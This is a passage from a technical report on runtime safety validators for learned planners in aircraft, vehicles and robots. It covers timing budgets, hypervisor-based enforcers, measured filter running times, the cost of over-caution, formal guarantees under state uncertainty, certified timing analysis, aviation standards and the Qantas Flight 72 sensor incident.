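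A single manoeuvre is not enough for every danger. The related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine manoeuvres, and fallbacks for different dangers can conflict, for example when an escape from another aircraft leads towards the ground. An integrated system can discard escapes that create a new danger, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Separate systems are easier to verify one by one, but they need a way to choose between their fallbacks. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it may take an aircraft outside its permitted airspace to avoid the ground.

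## How much time and performance do checking and repair cost?

Checking takes computing time while the machine keeps moving, and the validator has to finish before the plan it checks is due. Checking also reduces performance whenever the validator blocks or slows an action that would have been safe.

### The time budget

Before a new plan can start, the computer has to encode the current state as input for the planner, run the planner, check the proposal, repair it if necessary, and dispatch the result to the executor. The plan is on time if

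t_encode + t_plan + t_check + t_repair + t_dispatch ≤ t_due,

where t_due is the time from the snapshot of the system's state to the plan's first entry. Each term has to be a worst case. Suppose a plan is due after 10 ms, and the four steps other than repair take at most 6 ms together. If repair takes 1 ms on average but occasionally 5 ms, the average total is at most 7 ms, yet the slowest repairs can make the plan 1 ms late. The validator can prevent this by stopping every repair after 4 ms and dispatching the fallback instead. The published reconstruction times for rebuilt schedules are averages, so engineers can't use them for t_repair.

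Blanco and colleagues charge a similar sum to every scheduling period, without a repair term because their validator doesn't repair. Their learned scheduler runs every 5 ms and considers at most 64 tasks at a time. It always includes the hard tasks that are ready and fills the remaining places with soft ones, favouring clients whose targets the system is missing. Without this limit, planning would take longest when the system was busiest. The neural network needs 592 clock cycles per task on the smallest accelerator, which gives

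64 × 592 = 37,888 cycles.

At 1 GHz this takes 37.9 microseconds, or 0.76% of the 5 ms period. At the shortest period tested, 0.5 ms, it would take 7.6%.

These figures cover only the planner's inference. The paper gives a linear bound for the check, which means the check's time grows at most in proportion to the number of hard tasks. The check is probably fast because it only compares start and end times, but the bound doesn't give its time in microseconds. The 592 cycles are also a measurement, although the paper treats the total overhead as a worst case.

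*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) presents two algorithms with a step limit that depends only on the number of control inputs, n. Many optimisation programs repeat a calculation until the answer is accurate enough, so their number of steps varies. One of the paper's algorithms takes time proportional to n log n, and the other at most n². Engineers can also fix the number of comparisons in advance. The paper explains that to get a worst-case execution time (WCET), they would still have to analyse the compiled program on its processor, including how it handles exceptional numerical values.

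Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues (2025) point out in *MultiVic* that AI accelerators typically lack predictable timing because of memory interference, where the same calculation can take longer if another core needs the memory too. In their processor, a central core controls access to shared memory on a fixed schedule, and execution times vary very little.

### An enforcer that doesn't wait for the planner

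A planner may also crash or never finish, and a validator waiting for its output would then wait forever. De Niz, Andersson and colleagues address this problem in *Mixed-Trust Computing for Real-Time Systems* (2019). Their planner runs in a virtual machine with a full operating system, which is too complex to verify. A hypervisor, a small program that controls the hardware, runs beneath the virtual machine and prevents it from accessing the hypervisor's memory. Earlier work had formally verified this memory protection.

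The validator has two parts. The *logical enforcer* checks each command from the planner and replaces unsafe ones. The hypervisor protects the logical enforcer's memory, but the enforcer can't act until the planner delivers a command. The *temporal enforcer* runs inside the hypervisor and issues a default command, such as "hover" for a drone, if no checked command has arrived by a set time. It has its own hardware timer, which an attacker who controls the virtual machine can't change.

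The default command must be safe in every recoverable state, so that the temporal enforcer doesn't have to calculate anything from the current state. Not every machine has such a command; an F-16's recovery, for example, depends on which way up the aircraft is. The system also discards any planner command that arrives after the set time. Otherwise the machine could receive two commands in one period, or one based on old sensor data.

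Let D be the deadline for a command, measured from the start of the period. Let R be the longest time the temporal enforcer can need from the moment its timer goes off until it finishes. The timer must then go off no later than

E = D − R.

R is longer than the enforcer's own running time, C, because several tasks may have temporal enforcers and these can't interrupt each other. A lower-priority enforcer may have started just before the timer went off, and higher-priority ones may go next. If B is the longest running time of any lower-priority enforcer, the longest wait w is the smallest solution of

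w = B + Σ (⌊w/Tⱼ⌋ + 1) · Cⱼ.

The sum covers all higher-priority enforcers j, with periods Tⱼ and running times Cⱼ. If each enforcer finishes before its next run is due, R = w + C.

The researchers tested the design with a simulated drone whose mission computer sends a command every 50 ms. Suppose its enforcer takes 2 ms, a lower-priority enforcer takes 3 ms, and a higher-priority one takes 1 ms and runs every 20 ms. The longest wait is 3 + 1 = 4 ms. Adding the enforcer's own 2 ms makes R 6 ms, so the timer must go off by 44 ms. The enforcer then starts by 48 ms and finishes by 50 ms.

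The planner and the logical enforcer therefore have 44 ms, including any interruptions. The system stays safe if they miss this limit, but it becomes less useful. *Toward Precomputation in Real-Time Mixed-Trust Scheduling* (de Niz, Andersson and colleagues, 2020) explains that the planner has a guarantee so that a car makes progress instead of braking constantly.

The 2019 study generated 100,000 random sets of tasks for each setting to find out how often both guarantees are possible. By default, a set had ten tasks that together used 80% of one processor, and a tenth of each task's computing time went to its enforcer. When the researchers varied the load, the share of sets that could meet all deadlines began to fall just above 20% of the processor's time. When they varied the number of tasks, the share reached zero at about 115. It also dropped quickly as the enforcers took more of the computing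 time.

Much of this loss comes from tasks with short periods, which may have to wait for the enforcers of all the others. With the default settings, each task uses 8% of the processor's time and its enforcer uses 0.8%. If one task's period is 100 times as long as another's, the enforcer of the task with the longer period runs without a break for 80% of the shorter period. Real enforcers could be much shorter, since a command to hover takes the same time to send whatever the task's period. The results therefore support keeping enforcers short more than they show how much work a typical system can handle.

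The analysis also assumes that every enforcer runs in every period, although engineers expect to need them only in emergencies. The 2020 paper proposes using the reserved time to prepare a better response, for example by checking whether partial braking would be enough or by planning an escape path. If the preparation isn't complete when an emergency occurs, the enforcer issues its default command.

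The mechanism itself costs little. In an extended version of the 2019 paper, de Niz and colleagues measured these times on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, running at 1.2 GHz:

| Operation | Average (µs) | Longest observed (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Start a planner job | 7.8 | 9.1 |
| Switch between tasks | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Stop a task that exceeds its time | 26.3 | 42.9 |
| End a job and wait for the next period | 7.8 | 9.9 |
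| Find out how long enforcers interrupted a task | 7.5 | 11.3 |

The longest times add up to 78 microseconds, less than 0.2% of the drone's 50 ms period. The researchers consider this overhead reasonable for periods of tens of milliseconds or more.

They also crashed the virtual machine's operating system on purpose, and the temporal enforcers kept running in every period. For a task with a one-second period, the last normal job started at 3.17 seconds and the enforcer first acted at 5.15 seconds. The gap is almost two periods because the planner tends to deliver early in one period and the enforcer acts at the end of the next. A drone with a 50 ms period could therefore fly for almost 100 ms without a new command.

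### How delay turns into distance

If a vehicle moving at speed v starts to brake after a delay t and slows down at a constant rate a, its stopping distance is

v·t + v²/(2a).

The next table uses a braking rate of 5 m/s². The middle columns are for a vehicle at 10 m/s.

| Delay (s) | Distance before braking (m) | Total stopping distance (m) | Highest speed for stopping within 11 m (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
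| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 11 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 15 | 8.3 |

A slow validator reduces performance even if it never rejects a proposal, because the vehicle has to drive more slowly or keep a larger gap to allow for the delay. The total delay, from when a hazard appears until the brakes act, also includes sensing, communication and brake response. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that guarantees proved for continuous control don't automatically hold when commands come at intervals or arrive late.

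In *Safe Trajectory Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in Unforeseen Environments* (2017), a simulated vehicle planned a new path every 0.5 seconds, but comparing its possible positions with the obstacles took up to 3 seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation's clock while the program finished. A real vehicle moving at 10 m/s would travel 30 metres in 3 seconds, so it would have had to make an emergency stop each time.

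A validator can also start calculating early enough to finish before its safety margin runs out. The filter in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026) does this by predicting how quickly the margin could shrink. In a spacecraft experiment, it kept the craft safe while solving 142 optimisation problems, 94% fewer than the 2,401 solved by a filter that ran at fixed intervals. The safety guarantee holds only if there is a known upper bound on how long each problem takes to solve.

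### Measured running times

Many current checks take only a few milliseconds. Mehmood and colleagues measured the time needed to calculate all the positions that seven robots could reach when their sensors or movements are slightly uncertain. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) presents a shield for a robot arm that works next to a person. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) filters the commands of a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) filters the commands of learned cruise control. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) repairs planned paths that break a traffic rule.

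| Method | Problem size | Hardware | Time (ms) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability check | 7 robots, 28 variables | laptop, 2.7 GHz Xeon | 1.5 to 2 | approximate measurement |
| Robot-arm shield | one arm, one person | Core i7-10750H, one thread | 0.41 | average |
| Filter for the vision-language-action model | 5 barrier elements | CPU of a small onboard-type computer | 2.0 / 2.2 | median / 99th percentile |
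| Cruise-control filter | one controlled car | test computer's CPU | 1.59 | average |
| Trajectory repair | one car, paths of up to 4 seconds | AMD EPYC 7763 server, one thread | 114 | average |

None of these figures is a proven upper bound, and neither is the average for the hybrid cruise-control enforcer described earlier. About one step in a hundred takes longer than the 99th percentile, so a robot that runs its filter 50 times a second would exceed that time once every two seconds on average.

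The time reported for a filter can also leave out other work the filter depends on. In the vision-language-action test, one call to the planner took 177 ms on the fastest of three chips, so a 2 ms filter adds little. But the filter needs the locations of the hazards, and the object detector took 458 ms and the model that names the hazards took 1,146 ms. Both run only when the robot starts a new attempt. During the movement, a program that measures motion between camera images adds 3.1 ms at every fifth step.

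Trajectory repair on a server took less than 200 ms in over 96% of 150 recorded traffic scenes. The test car, a Volkswagen van, planned every 200 ms, so the slowest repairs would be late even if its computer were as fast as the server. In a test at a stop line, the van waited about 5 seconds instead of the intended 3 because processing the sensor data slowed down the planning and repair programs. The extra wait was harmless, but the same slowdown in front of a pedestrian would increase the stopping distance. Engineers therefore need to measure a validator's speed on the vehicle's own computer while all the other programs are running.

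### The price of caution

A check that takes less computing time can reduce the machine's performance much more than a slower check does. In the robot-arm study, which shows this most clearly, researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks, and simulated how much several safety methods would have slowed a robot working in the same space. Efficiency is the share of its planned movement that the robot completed, compared with a robot without any safety method. The table lists the four methods that the researchers consider provably safe under their assumptions.

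| Method | Average computing time (ms) | Efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when a person is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 0.09 | 6.8 |
| Stop at the last moment that still prevents contact while moving | 0.15 | 59.2 |
| Limit the energy of every possible contact | 0.36 | 82.3 |
| Allow more energy where the robot can't trap a body part | 0.41 | 92.6 |

The last method takes 0.32 ms longer than the simplest one and lets the robot do almost 14 times as much. The extra time hardly mattered because the real robot's control cycle was 6 ms long. Part of the gain comes from a different safety rule, since only the last two methods permit harmless contact. But the last method also outperforms the third, which applies the strictest energy limit to every contact, by ten percentage points while taking 0.05 ms longer.

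Rejecting good proposals is another form of over-caution. Trajectory repair succeeded in about 99% of scenes with stop lines and of scenes with safe distances and speed limits, but in only 75% of scenes where the car had to give way at an intersection. Some repairs failed because no legal path existed, and others because the program described the area where the two vehicles' lanes cross too coarsely. After a failed repair, the car needs a fail-safe path. The two competing planners, which replanned the whole path, each succeeded in only about a third of the intersection scenes. In the 2017 simulations, the vehicle braked in front of an obstacle even though the obstacle had an opening wide enough to drive through.

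An unnecessary fallback prevents Blanco and colleagues' system from using the slack from tasks that finish early, and it may force a robot to stop. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts fail-safe interventions and tests ways to reduce them. In a task with a robot arm and a person, one learning method couldn't find a controller that both performed well and needed fewer interventions, even after extensive tuning. Two other methods, which change the planner's commands before the fail-safe has to intervene, added no significant computing time.

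### What a study should report

The share of safe proposals that a validator rejects measures its over-caution. Its overall rejection rate is less useful for this because it may be high simply because the planner is bad. Suppose a planner makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are unsafe, and the validator rejects 150, including all the unsafe ones. It has rejected 15% of all proposals, but only 50 of the 900 safe ones, or 5.6%. Researchers can estimate this second figure by retesting the rejected proposals offline with a slower, more exact method. For large scheduling problems, no exact method may be fast enough even offline, so researchers may have to use smaller problems.

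A useful study would therefore report:

- the longest running time observed, the number of runs and, if one exists, a proven bound, together with the hardware, the problem size and the other programs running at the time
- the shares of proposals that the validator accepts, repairs and rejects, and the share of safe proposals among the rejected ones
- how much the repairs change the proposals, how often the machine stops, and how long it stays in its fallback
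- how well the machine does its job with and without the validator.

The cruise-control study covers many of these points, reporting collisions, how accurately the car follows its target, how jerky the ride is, and how often and how strongly the filter corrects a command. It also treats the safety of the fallback separately, which matters because even a dangerous fallback has little effect on an overall average if it rarely runs.

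## What is guaranteed, and on which assumptions?

Validators appeal to engineers largely because they are supposed to make it possible to retrain or replace the planner without redoing the safety argument. This depends on six premises. Even if engineers establish all six for one planner, some may fail for a new planner with the same validator.

De Niz, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, describe a small experiment that involves all six. A person flew a miniature drone indoors with a game controller while an enforcer kept it inside a virtual fence. The person stood in for a learned planner, since nobody can fully model the behaviour of either in advance. The enforcer passed each command on unless the drone came within a distance of

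δ_B + δ_P

from the fence. Here δ_P is the distance the drone can fly in one control period, and δ_B is the distance its inertia carries it after a correction. Closer to the fence, the enforcer chose a heading that led away from it.

| Premise | In the drone experiment | Would be false if, for example |
|---|---|---|
| No other route to the actuators | every command passes through the enforcer | another program could also command the motors |
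| Correct rule | the fence encloses only permitted space | someone entered a wrong corner coordinate |
| Sound check | the enforcer passes only commands that leave a way to stay inside | its value for δ_B were too small |
| Safe fallback | hovering keeps the drone where it is | a draught could push a hovering drone over the fence |
| Adequate knowledge of the state | six cameras measure the drone's position | something hid the drone's reflective markers |
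| Valid timing bounds | a safe command arrives in every period | the check ran past the end of the period |

The timing premise was the hardest to meet. The enforcer's check used Z3, a general-purpose program for solving logical formulas. Even after speeding up the check, the researchers never obtained a guaranteed worst-case execution time (WCET). They added a temporal enforcer that made the drone hover when a check ran late, and the drone stayed inside the fence.

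The check and the fallback also rely on a model of how the machine moves. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds when the real machine deviates significantly from that model.

### Why repeated tries can defeat a check

Some validators test each candidate statistically, for example with a learned critic or random simulations. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie et al., 2026) shows how such a test can fail even if its stated error rate is correct.

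Suppose the test wrongly admits 5% of unsafe candidates. The planner submits one candidate after another, and the machine carries out the first that passes. If all the candidates are unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k candidates passes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ.

The chance that the test admits at least one unsafe candidate is 5% if the planner submits one unsafe candidate, 40% if it submits ten and 92% if it submits fifty. Even a planner that isn't malicious can submit many candidates, because many planners routinely retry after a rejection or generate several at once. Zhong and colleagues' robot planner proposes up to 16 movements at a time. If all 16 were unsafe, a test of this kind would admit at least one in 56% of cases, but that robot's shield uses deterministic checks instead.

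The increase in risk depends on how the test's errors are related. Ten tries are no riskier than one if the test makes the same error on every candidate, but the risk reaches 50% after ten tries if its errors never coincide.

With a fixed list of ten candidates, engineers could lower the error rate of each test to 0.5%, which keeps the chance of any error at or below 5%. But a steering angle can take any value in a range, so there is no short list of candidates to divide the risk among.

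An exact check doesn't have this problem. If a planner submits the braking timetable fifty times with a start at 11 milliseconds, the check rejects it every time, because the data doesn't arrive until 12 milliseconds.

### The whole admitted set must be safe

Wan and colleagues call an action viable if it breaks no rule and still leaves the fallback able to keep the machine safe. Let V(x) be the set of viable actions in the true state x. Before each decision, the validator computes a set A of actions it will admit. The machine carries out the planner's choice if it is in A, and otherwise starts the fallback.

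The validator makes a *setwise failure* if A contains even one action outside V(x). The first half of the theorem states that

the highest probability, over all planners, of carrying out a non-viable proposal = the probability of a setwise failure.

The proof has two parts. If the machine carries out a non-viable proposal, that proposal must be in A, so a setwise failure has occurred. Conversely, whenever A contains a non-viable action, some planner would choose it. The theorem allows for planners that know the true state, the sensor noise and the set A, so it covers retrained planners, planners that retry, and attackers.

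Testing candidates one by one therefore doesn't measure the relevant risk, which is that A contains at least one candidate that shouldn't be there. In the earlier example, each of the fifty candidates has a 5% chance of wrongly entering A, but the chance that at least one does is 92%.

The other half of the theorem covers a whole run of T decisions. The validator rarely knows the exact state, so it works with a region that should contain it, and it should admit only actions that are viable everywhere in that region. The probability that the machine ever breaks a safety rule is then at most

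Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η.

- Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the validator's region during the run.
- ε_t is the probability that, at decision t, the validator admits an action that isn't viable everywhere in the region.
- η is the probability that the safety case made at design time doesn't hold, for example because the fallback fails.

Every action the machine carries out is safe unless at least one of these errors occurs, so the sum of their probabilities bounds the probability of a violation. No term in the sum depends on the planner, so the bound still holds if engineers replace the planner during a run.

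A controller that makes 50 decisions per second makes 180,000 in an hour. If each decision had a one-in-a-billion chance of a wrong admission, these chances would sum to 0.00018 per hour, or about one in 5,600. To keep the sum to one in a billion per hour, the chance for each decision would have to be below 6 in 10¹⁵, which no practical number of tests could confirm.

If a deterministic check provably admits only actions that are viable throughout the region, every ε_t is zero and the bound shrinks to Γ + η. Engineers settle η before the machine runs, so state-estimation errors are the only statistical risk that the validator adds during operation.

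For example, the cart on a rail must keep its speed within v² ≤ 2(10 − x). If the sensor puts the cart between 7.9 and 8.1 metres, the validator must assume 8.1, which limits its speed to 1.95 m/s. A sensor accurate to a centimetre would raise the limit to almost 2 m/s. Better sensors therefore let the machine do more under the same guarantee.

For a timetable, the state is mainly which processors work and which tasks have finished. Γ is then the chance that the validator's record of these facts is wrong, for instance because a processor has failed and the validator hasn't detected it yet.

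Suppose the validator estimates 13 quantities and gives each a range that contains the true value 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 13 ranges are right together only 51% of the time. To make them all right at least 95% of the time, however the errors are related, engineers can widen each range from 1.96 to 2.89 standard deviations. The validator must then treat a larger region as possible, so it admits fewer actions.

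### How a new planner can reopen the argument

The theorem requires each of its bounds to hold for every planner. If engineers estimate a bound from one planner's behaviour, it is not guaranteed to hold for others, and they often do not notice.

Engineers may set the validator's ranges for sensor error using recordings of the machine under its old planner. A new planner may drive faster or visit places where the sensors work less well. Wan and colleagues point out that ranges calibrated on one planner's runs don't necessarily hold for other planners. Ranges based on fixed physical limits to sensor noise do hold, because they don't depend on how the planner chooses its actions.

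The fallback can cause a similar problem. Suppose it fails once in every 10,000 runs. If the original planner triggers it once per 1,000 hours, engineers can expect one fallback failure every 10 million hours. If the retrained planner triggers it every hour, they can expect one every 10,000 hours, even though the fallback and the validator have not changed. A valid η must therefore allow for a planner that triggers the fallback as often as possible.

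Information from the planner can also weaken the check. If a rule skips the check when the planner reports high confidence, an overconfident planner can bypass the validator. But the validator can safely use the planner's suggestions to narrow the admitted set, because removing actions from a safe set leaves a safe set. Black-Box Simplex also uses untrusted backup plans safely, because its validator checks every plan before storing it.

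If the planner can sometimes reach the actuators directly, the bound no longer applies. If this happens with probability p, the risk is at least p times the planner's own rate of non-viable actions, which the validator does not limit. Engineers who install a new planner together with new drivers or a new network connection should recheck the premise that the planner cannot bypass the validator. The hypervisor in de Niz and colleagues' earlier work protects part of this premise by isolating the validator's memory from the planner.

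The theorem covers one validator on one path to the actuators. A car with separate validators for steering and braking would need a new analysis, because each might lack information about the other's next action.

These conditions guarantee safety but not performance. The theorem doesn't show that setwise soundness is necessary for safety. An action outside V(x) isn't guaranteed to be safe, but it may be harmless.

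Wan and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical and assumes that engineers already have a way to compute the viable actions and a certified fallback. For many machines, producing these two things is most of the work. The theorem establishes what the engineers have to prove and shows that testing candidates one by one is not a substitute.

### When two states look alike

Suppose a car approaches a bend at 20 m/s. This speed is safe on a dry road and unsafe on ice, but the car's sensors give the same readings in both cases. Any validator that accepts this speed on the dry road must accept it equally often on ice.

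Wan and colleagues turn this observation into a general limit. Let α be the highest acceptable probability of a setwise failure on the ice, and β the probability that the validator refuses the safe speed on the dry road. Let δ be the *total variation distance* between the sensor readings in the two states, meaning the largest difference in probability that any event based on the readings can have. Then

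α + β + δ ≥ 1.

On ice, the validator admits 20 m/s with probability at most α. On the dry road, that probability can be higher by at most δ, so it is at most α + δ. The probability of admitting 20 m/s on the dry road is 1 − β by definition, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ.

If the readings are identical, δ is 0, and a validator with a 1% limit on errors can admit the speed on a dry road in at most 1% of cases. If δ is 0.5, the maximum rises to 51%. Admitting the speed in 95% of cases requires sensors that make δ at least 0.94. No algorithm can avoid this limit, because the proof uses only the information in the readings.

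More measurements may help. For a common type of sensor model with normally distributed noise, T measurements give

δ ≤ ½ · √T · d,

where d is the difference between the two states' average readings, in standard deviations of the noise. If d is 0.1, a hundred measurements raise δ to at most 0.5, and reaching 0.94 takes at least 354. The validator may not have time for that many before the bend. If d is 0, even a million measurements leave δ at 0. The car would need a different kind of measurement, such as a light touch of the brakes to test the grip.

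Engineers still have several ways to keep the car safe. They can show at design time that ice won't occur where the car operates, or permit only speeds that are safe on both surfaces. If no such speed exists, the car has to use its fallback, which must itself work on ice. Each option limits where the car can go or how fast it can drive.

The limit applies only to actions that are safe in one state and unsafe in the other. A validator can still be both reliable and useful if enough other actions are safe in both states.

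### Who checks the validator?

The theorem describes a mathematical check, so the guarantee may not hold if there is an error in the program that implements the check, the processor that runs it, or the calculated timing figures.

Timing calculations deserve particular suspicion. *CertiCAN* (Fradet, Guo and Quinton) recounts that a method published in the 1990s for calculating message delays on the CAN bus, a network that most cars use, contained an error that other researchers found and corrected only in 2007. *Foundational Response-Time Analysis as Explainable Evidence of Timeliness* (Maida, Bozhko and Brandenburg, 2022) cites eight refuted methods for on-chip networks alone, and concludes that engineers would be foolish to trust an analysis just because it passed peer review. Even a correct method can give wrong results if a programmer misunderstands it, a number overflows, or the program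 misreads its input file.

Verifying a whole analysis program would take enormous effort, and Maida and colleagues knew of no one who had done it for this kind of tool. Two easier approaches check each result rather than the program, much as a validator checks a planner's proposals.

Fradet and colleagues' tool, CertiCAN, checks the delay bounds that a commercial program calculates for a CAN network, without access to the program's source code. CertiCAN first computes a quick overestimate of the longest delay. If the claimed bound is at least as large, it is safe. Otherwise, CertiCAN examines in more detail only the situations in which the overestimate exceeds the claimed bound.

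The researchers tested CertiCAN on 3,000 generated car networks with 7 to 15 control units. On a laptop, a check took 3.7 seconds on average and 24 seconds at most, while the commercial program needed about two hours for the most complex networks. The proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, has checked every step of the almost 19,000-line proof that CertiCAN's method is correct. The proof builds on Prosa, the library of computer-checked scheduling proofs also used for transfer schedulability.

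The proof does not cover three things. A person has to confirm that the definitions describe a real CAN network, because a computer can only check that the proof follows from them. The model leaves out clock drift on the assumption that it is negligible over short intervals. Maida and colleagues note that the code that reads CertiCAN's input isn't verified.

Maida and colleagues' own tool, POET, instead produces a proof with each answer. The engineer lists the tasks with their worst-case execution times and deadlines, POET writes a certificate of about 200 lines for each task, and Coq checks it. A bug in POET may make a bound too cautious, but Coq will reject a proof of a bound that is too low.

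Coq would also accept an empty certificate, because an empty file contains no proof that could fail. The engineer should therefore confirm that the certificate lists the right tasks and states the expected result. POET covers only independent tasks on a single processor, so it can't certify the braking timetable, in which tasks on several computers exchange data. POET could still help show that a validator running alongside other tasks finishes on time.

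Both tools work before the machine runs, and development continues. Prosa's *A Foundation for Formally Proven Schedulability Analysis* lists an October 2025 release that supports processors that aren't always fully available to the tasks, and a new version of POET in January 2026.

A correct proof about a scheduler can still mislead if the real scheduler works differently. *RefinedProsa* (Bedarkar, Elbeheiry et al., 2025) cites two published analyses of ROS 2, widely used software for robots, that guaranteed certain tasks would finish within a fixed time. Other researchers then found cases in which a task never ran. The analyses had missed these cases because they misdescribed how ROS 2 builds its list of waiting tasks.

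Bedarkar and colleagues close this gap for a small scheduler written in C. They prove that the code always performs its basic actions, such as reading a message or choosing a job, in the order the model assumes. They use this to bound the time from each job's arrival to its completion, including the scheduler's own work. The WCET of each basic action is still an assumption, which engineers have to support with measurements or a separate analysis. The scheduler also can't interrupt a job that runs too long. If the planner and validator shared a processor under such a scheduler, a planner stuck in a loop would keep the validator from running.

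WCETs are therefore a weak point in all of these proofs. If a task is assumed to take at most 10 milliseconds but sometimes takes 12, even a fully verified validator will accept timetables that fail.

### What the standards require

The closest match to the validators in this report is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269-21. ASTM is an international standards organisation, and this standard is still active. It describes an architecture with four trusted parts around an untrusted function:

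- an input manager, which handles the data that the other parts use
- a safety monitor, which detects when the function approaches a limit
- a recovery function, which is the fallback
- a switch between the untrusted function and the fallback.

The standard is intended for drones, though it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems. It lets developers use functions that they couldn't certify by traditional means, including car components and software without available source code. The trusted parts must meet the level of assurance set by a separate safety assessment. The appendices contain worked examples, including ground collision avoidance, a machine-learning autopilot and the calculation of time limits.

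ASTM words the central promise more cautiously than many research papers do. Developers may upgrade the untrusted function after certification, and the standard aims to "minimize subsequent modifications to the certification or approval", rather than eliminate them. This caution is appropriate because a new planner can undermine old premises. The standard also leaves the integration of hardware and software to other processes, although several of the premises depend on it.

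A separate standard will cover the development of the learned components. SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aviation standards, have worked on it together since 2019 under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that same month, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the responsible working group, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

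The working group also plans a report, due in June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. Many of the planners that validators protect, including Blanco and colleagues' scheduler, use reinforcement learning. Their developers may therefore have to wait longer for complete guidance, which makes an argument based on the validator more attractive in the meantime.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is moving towards AI requirements for individual areas of aviation. According to *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026), the EASA and FAA frameworks both place a learned component behind an independently designed monitor, with hard limits and human supervision. The researchers work for a company that builds such a system. They caution that the documents they compare, which range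 from concept papers to a draft standard, don't amount to a single certification regime.

Fradet and colleagues note that the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 and its counterpart for aviation software, DO-178C, both advocate formal methods, meaning mathematical proof as part of development.

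## When does repair fail?

A repair can fail because no valid output exists or because the repair method fails to find one that exists. In the five-task example, no schedule could meet a deadline of 59 ms. At 62 ms, a valid schedule existed, but the planner's order did not produce it.

While the machine is running, the validator often can't determine which of the two has happened, so it makes only a limited number of repair attempts.

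Offline experiments can separate failures caused by poor choices from those caused by poor proposals. In their robot simulations, Zhong and colleagues included an "oracle" that always chose the proposed movement with the best actual outcome. It completed 74% of tasks, compared with 62% for their full system. Better choices could therefore have raised the completion rate by up to 12 percentage points, but the remaining 26% of tasks needed better proposals.

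Other failures are harder to notice because the repair succeeds by the validator's own rules.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inputs | the check is right for a situation that isn't the real one | check the data's age and plausibility, and add margins |
| Timing anomaly | a task ends early and the later tasks run in a worse order | fix the start times or the order |
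| Wrong goal | the plan meets its deadlines but controls the machine badly | check the machine's motion too |
| No progress | the machine keeps changing plans or stays stopped | keep a plan unless another is clearly better, and call for help |
| Harmful fallback | the fallback is dangerous in the current state | choose the fallback to suit the state |
| Shared fault | one fault disables several protections | separate their hardware, data and design |

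### Wrong inputs

Data can go out of date while the computer is still working. The survey *Physical AI* describes a robot whose target is correct when chosen but outdated before the robot acts. The usual remedy is to limit how old the data can be. In one version of Zhong's system, a nearby server ranks the robot's possible movements. If the ranking doesn't arrive within 300 ms, as happened in 0.4% of decisions, the robot chooses without it. This makes the robot less effective but leaves its shield unchanged.

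An age limit doesn't help if the data is fresh but wrong. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced this to false data from one of three sensor units. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members (*In-flight upset*, 2011).

The aircraft's flight computers did part of a validator's job by overriding the controls when a stall seemed close, although the aircraft had no learned planner. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The computers received three readings of this angle and normally used the average of readings 1 and 2. If either differed too much from the middle of the three readings, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a reading stayed wrong for more than a second,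 they rejected it for the rest of the flight.

This method handled almost every kind of error, but when the 1.2-second wait ended, the computers accepted one new average without comparing the readings or limiting how far the value could jump. On Flight 72, a false spike in reading 1 started the wait but ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit. A second spike was present just as the wait ended.

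In Airbus's reconstruction, reading 1 was then 50.6° and reading 2 was 2.3°, so their average jumped to about 26°. Two automatic protections responded together and moved the elevators (the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose) by 10°. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' control sticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

Using the middle reading would have excluded the spike. The designers had avoided this method because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong in the same way, which makes the middle reading wrong even when sensor 1 is correct.

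Airbus redesigned the algorithm after the accident, and the manufacturer of the sensor unit agreed to improve the unit's fault detection. Comparing three readings can still fail, because two similar errors can outvote the correct reading. Airbus had considered this case during development and judged it extremely improbable. The problem with the two spikes had gone undetected in reviews, a safety assessment and simulations, and it caused a pitch-down only once in more than 28 million flight hours.

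Engineers can also limit the harm from a mistaken intervention. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only if the high value lasted at least two seconds, long enough for the computers to reject a faulty reading. This delay also slows the response to a real stall. The other protection worked only at high speed with the landing gear and flaps retracted. The ATSB concluded that the spikes could not realistically have caused a pitch-down close to the ground.

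### Wrong running times and wrong models

An underestimated worst-case execution time (WCET) can make a valid timetable fail. If the sensor task in the braking example takes 11 ms instead of its assumed maximum of 10 ms, the new reading misses its message slot, which begins at 10 ms. The braking task still starts on time at 12 ms, but it uses the previous cycle's reading, so its data is one cycle older than planned.

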